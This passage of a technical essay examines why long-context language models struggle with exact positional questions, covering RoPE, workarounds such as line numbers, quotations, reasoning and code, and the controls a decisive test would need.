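A change in training can help even if RoPE stays the same. *Shuffle the Context* describes a method that renumbers the positions in a training text and teaches the model to make the same predictions as before. The method improved Llama 3 8B's results on RULER at 64K tokens by up to 12%. As with random position numbers, this gain may not extend to questions about exact positions.

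Tokenisation can make a simple question about position hard, because the nth character may not be in the nth token. But it doesn't explain the main results here, because Wen and colleagues chose symbols to suit each model's tokeniser, and Zhang and colleagues found the gap between forward and backward questions with both single-token letters and longer words.

Some tests also go beyond the training length. For example, Qwen3-32B was tested on counting at 100K tokens, although its original context is 32,768 tokens and the main runs did not use YaRN. Wertheimer and colleagues showed that beyond the training length, heads can stop attending to the first token by default. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) states that models generalise reliably only to offsets they met in training.

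### Ways around the problem

If each line of a file begins with its number, a model can find a line by matching text rather than by working out its position. An attention head can match "5001" in the question with "5001" in the file, so it doesn't have to resolve a distance of many thousands of tokens. The numbers take up extra tokens, and the model still has to connect each number with the line that follows it, but only over a short distance.

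A quotation can serve as an anchor in the same way. A coding agent can quote the text it wants to replace, and ordinary software can then find it. *TimeStampEval* uses fuzzy matching, which also accepts approximate matches, to improve search accuracy. A quotation has to be long enough to include something distinctive, because it fails if the same words occur more than once.

Written reasoning lets a model number the items itself. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' letter lists rose from 63% to 94%, though the smaller Qwen3.5 models gained little or nothing. In long texts, a model can reach its output token limit before it finishes. When there was one item to count in 100K tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 trials without reasoning and 14 with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, it reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens.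 In the tests by Yen and colleagues, raising the limit from 8K to 16K tokens sometimes helped, but going beyond 16K did not.

A short program avoids most of these problems because it can split a text into lines and return exactly line 5,001 or the second-to-last line. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code for tasks that involve tracking changes, so the models' scores understate what an agent with tools could do.

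Other methods shorten the text the model has to handle. Du, Tian and colleagues prompt the model to recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem. Moving the evidence next to the question did not prevent the drop in performance, so the recited evidence probably has to replace the long input rather than be added after it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trains a model to manage its own context. On a RULER task about the most common words in a text, the model used a strategy that loses information, and its results worsened as the text grew.

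### What a decisive test would hold fixed

To test whether RoPE causes a failure, researchers would have to train models of the same size on the same data and change only the encoding. Wen and colleagues did this in their copying experiments, using small models and short training strings. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* goes further in one respect by varying the rotary frequencies. Neither comparison includes a large language model trained on long texts.

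The test questions need controls too. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) surveyed reasoning benchmarks and found none that controls the position of the task, the filler text and the length together. Li recommends realistic tasks, such as connecting the use of a function with its definition in another file. These tasks measure how useful a model is, but they can't isolate position because the model can find the definition by the function's name. A test of position needs many identical items, a version with distinct items for comparison, and texts no longer than those in training.

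With RoPE, researchers can also leave a gap in the position numbers, so that a target 1,000 tokens back has the same rotation as one 50,000 tokens back. If the model has trained on such distances, this changes the distance without changing the number of competing tokens. Adding tokens without increasing the largest position number would do the reverse. The type of error would also help distinguish small neighbour gaps from semantic reversal, since the first should mostly produce answers that are off by one, and the second should lead to the wrong item regardless of its position.
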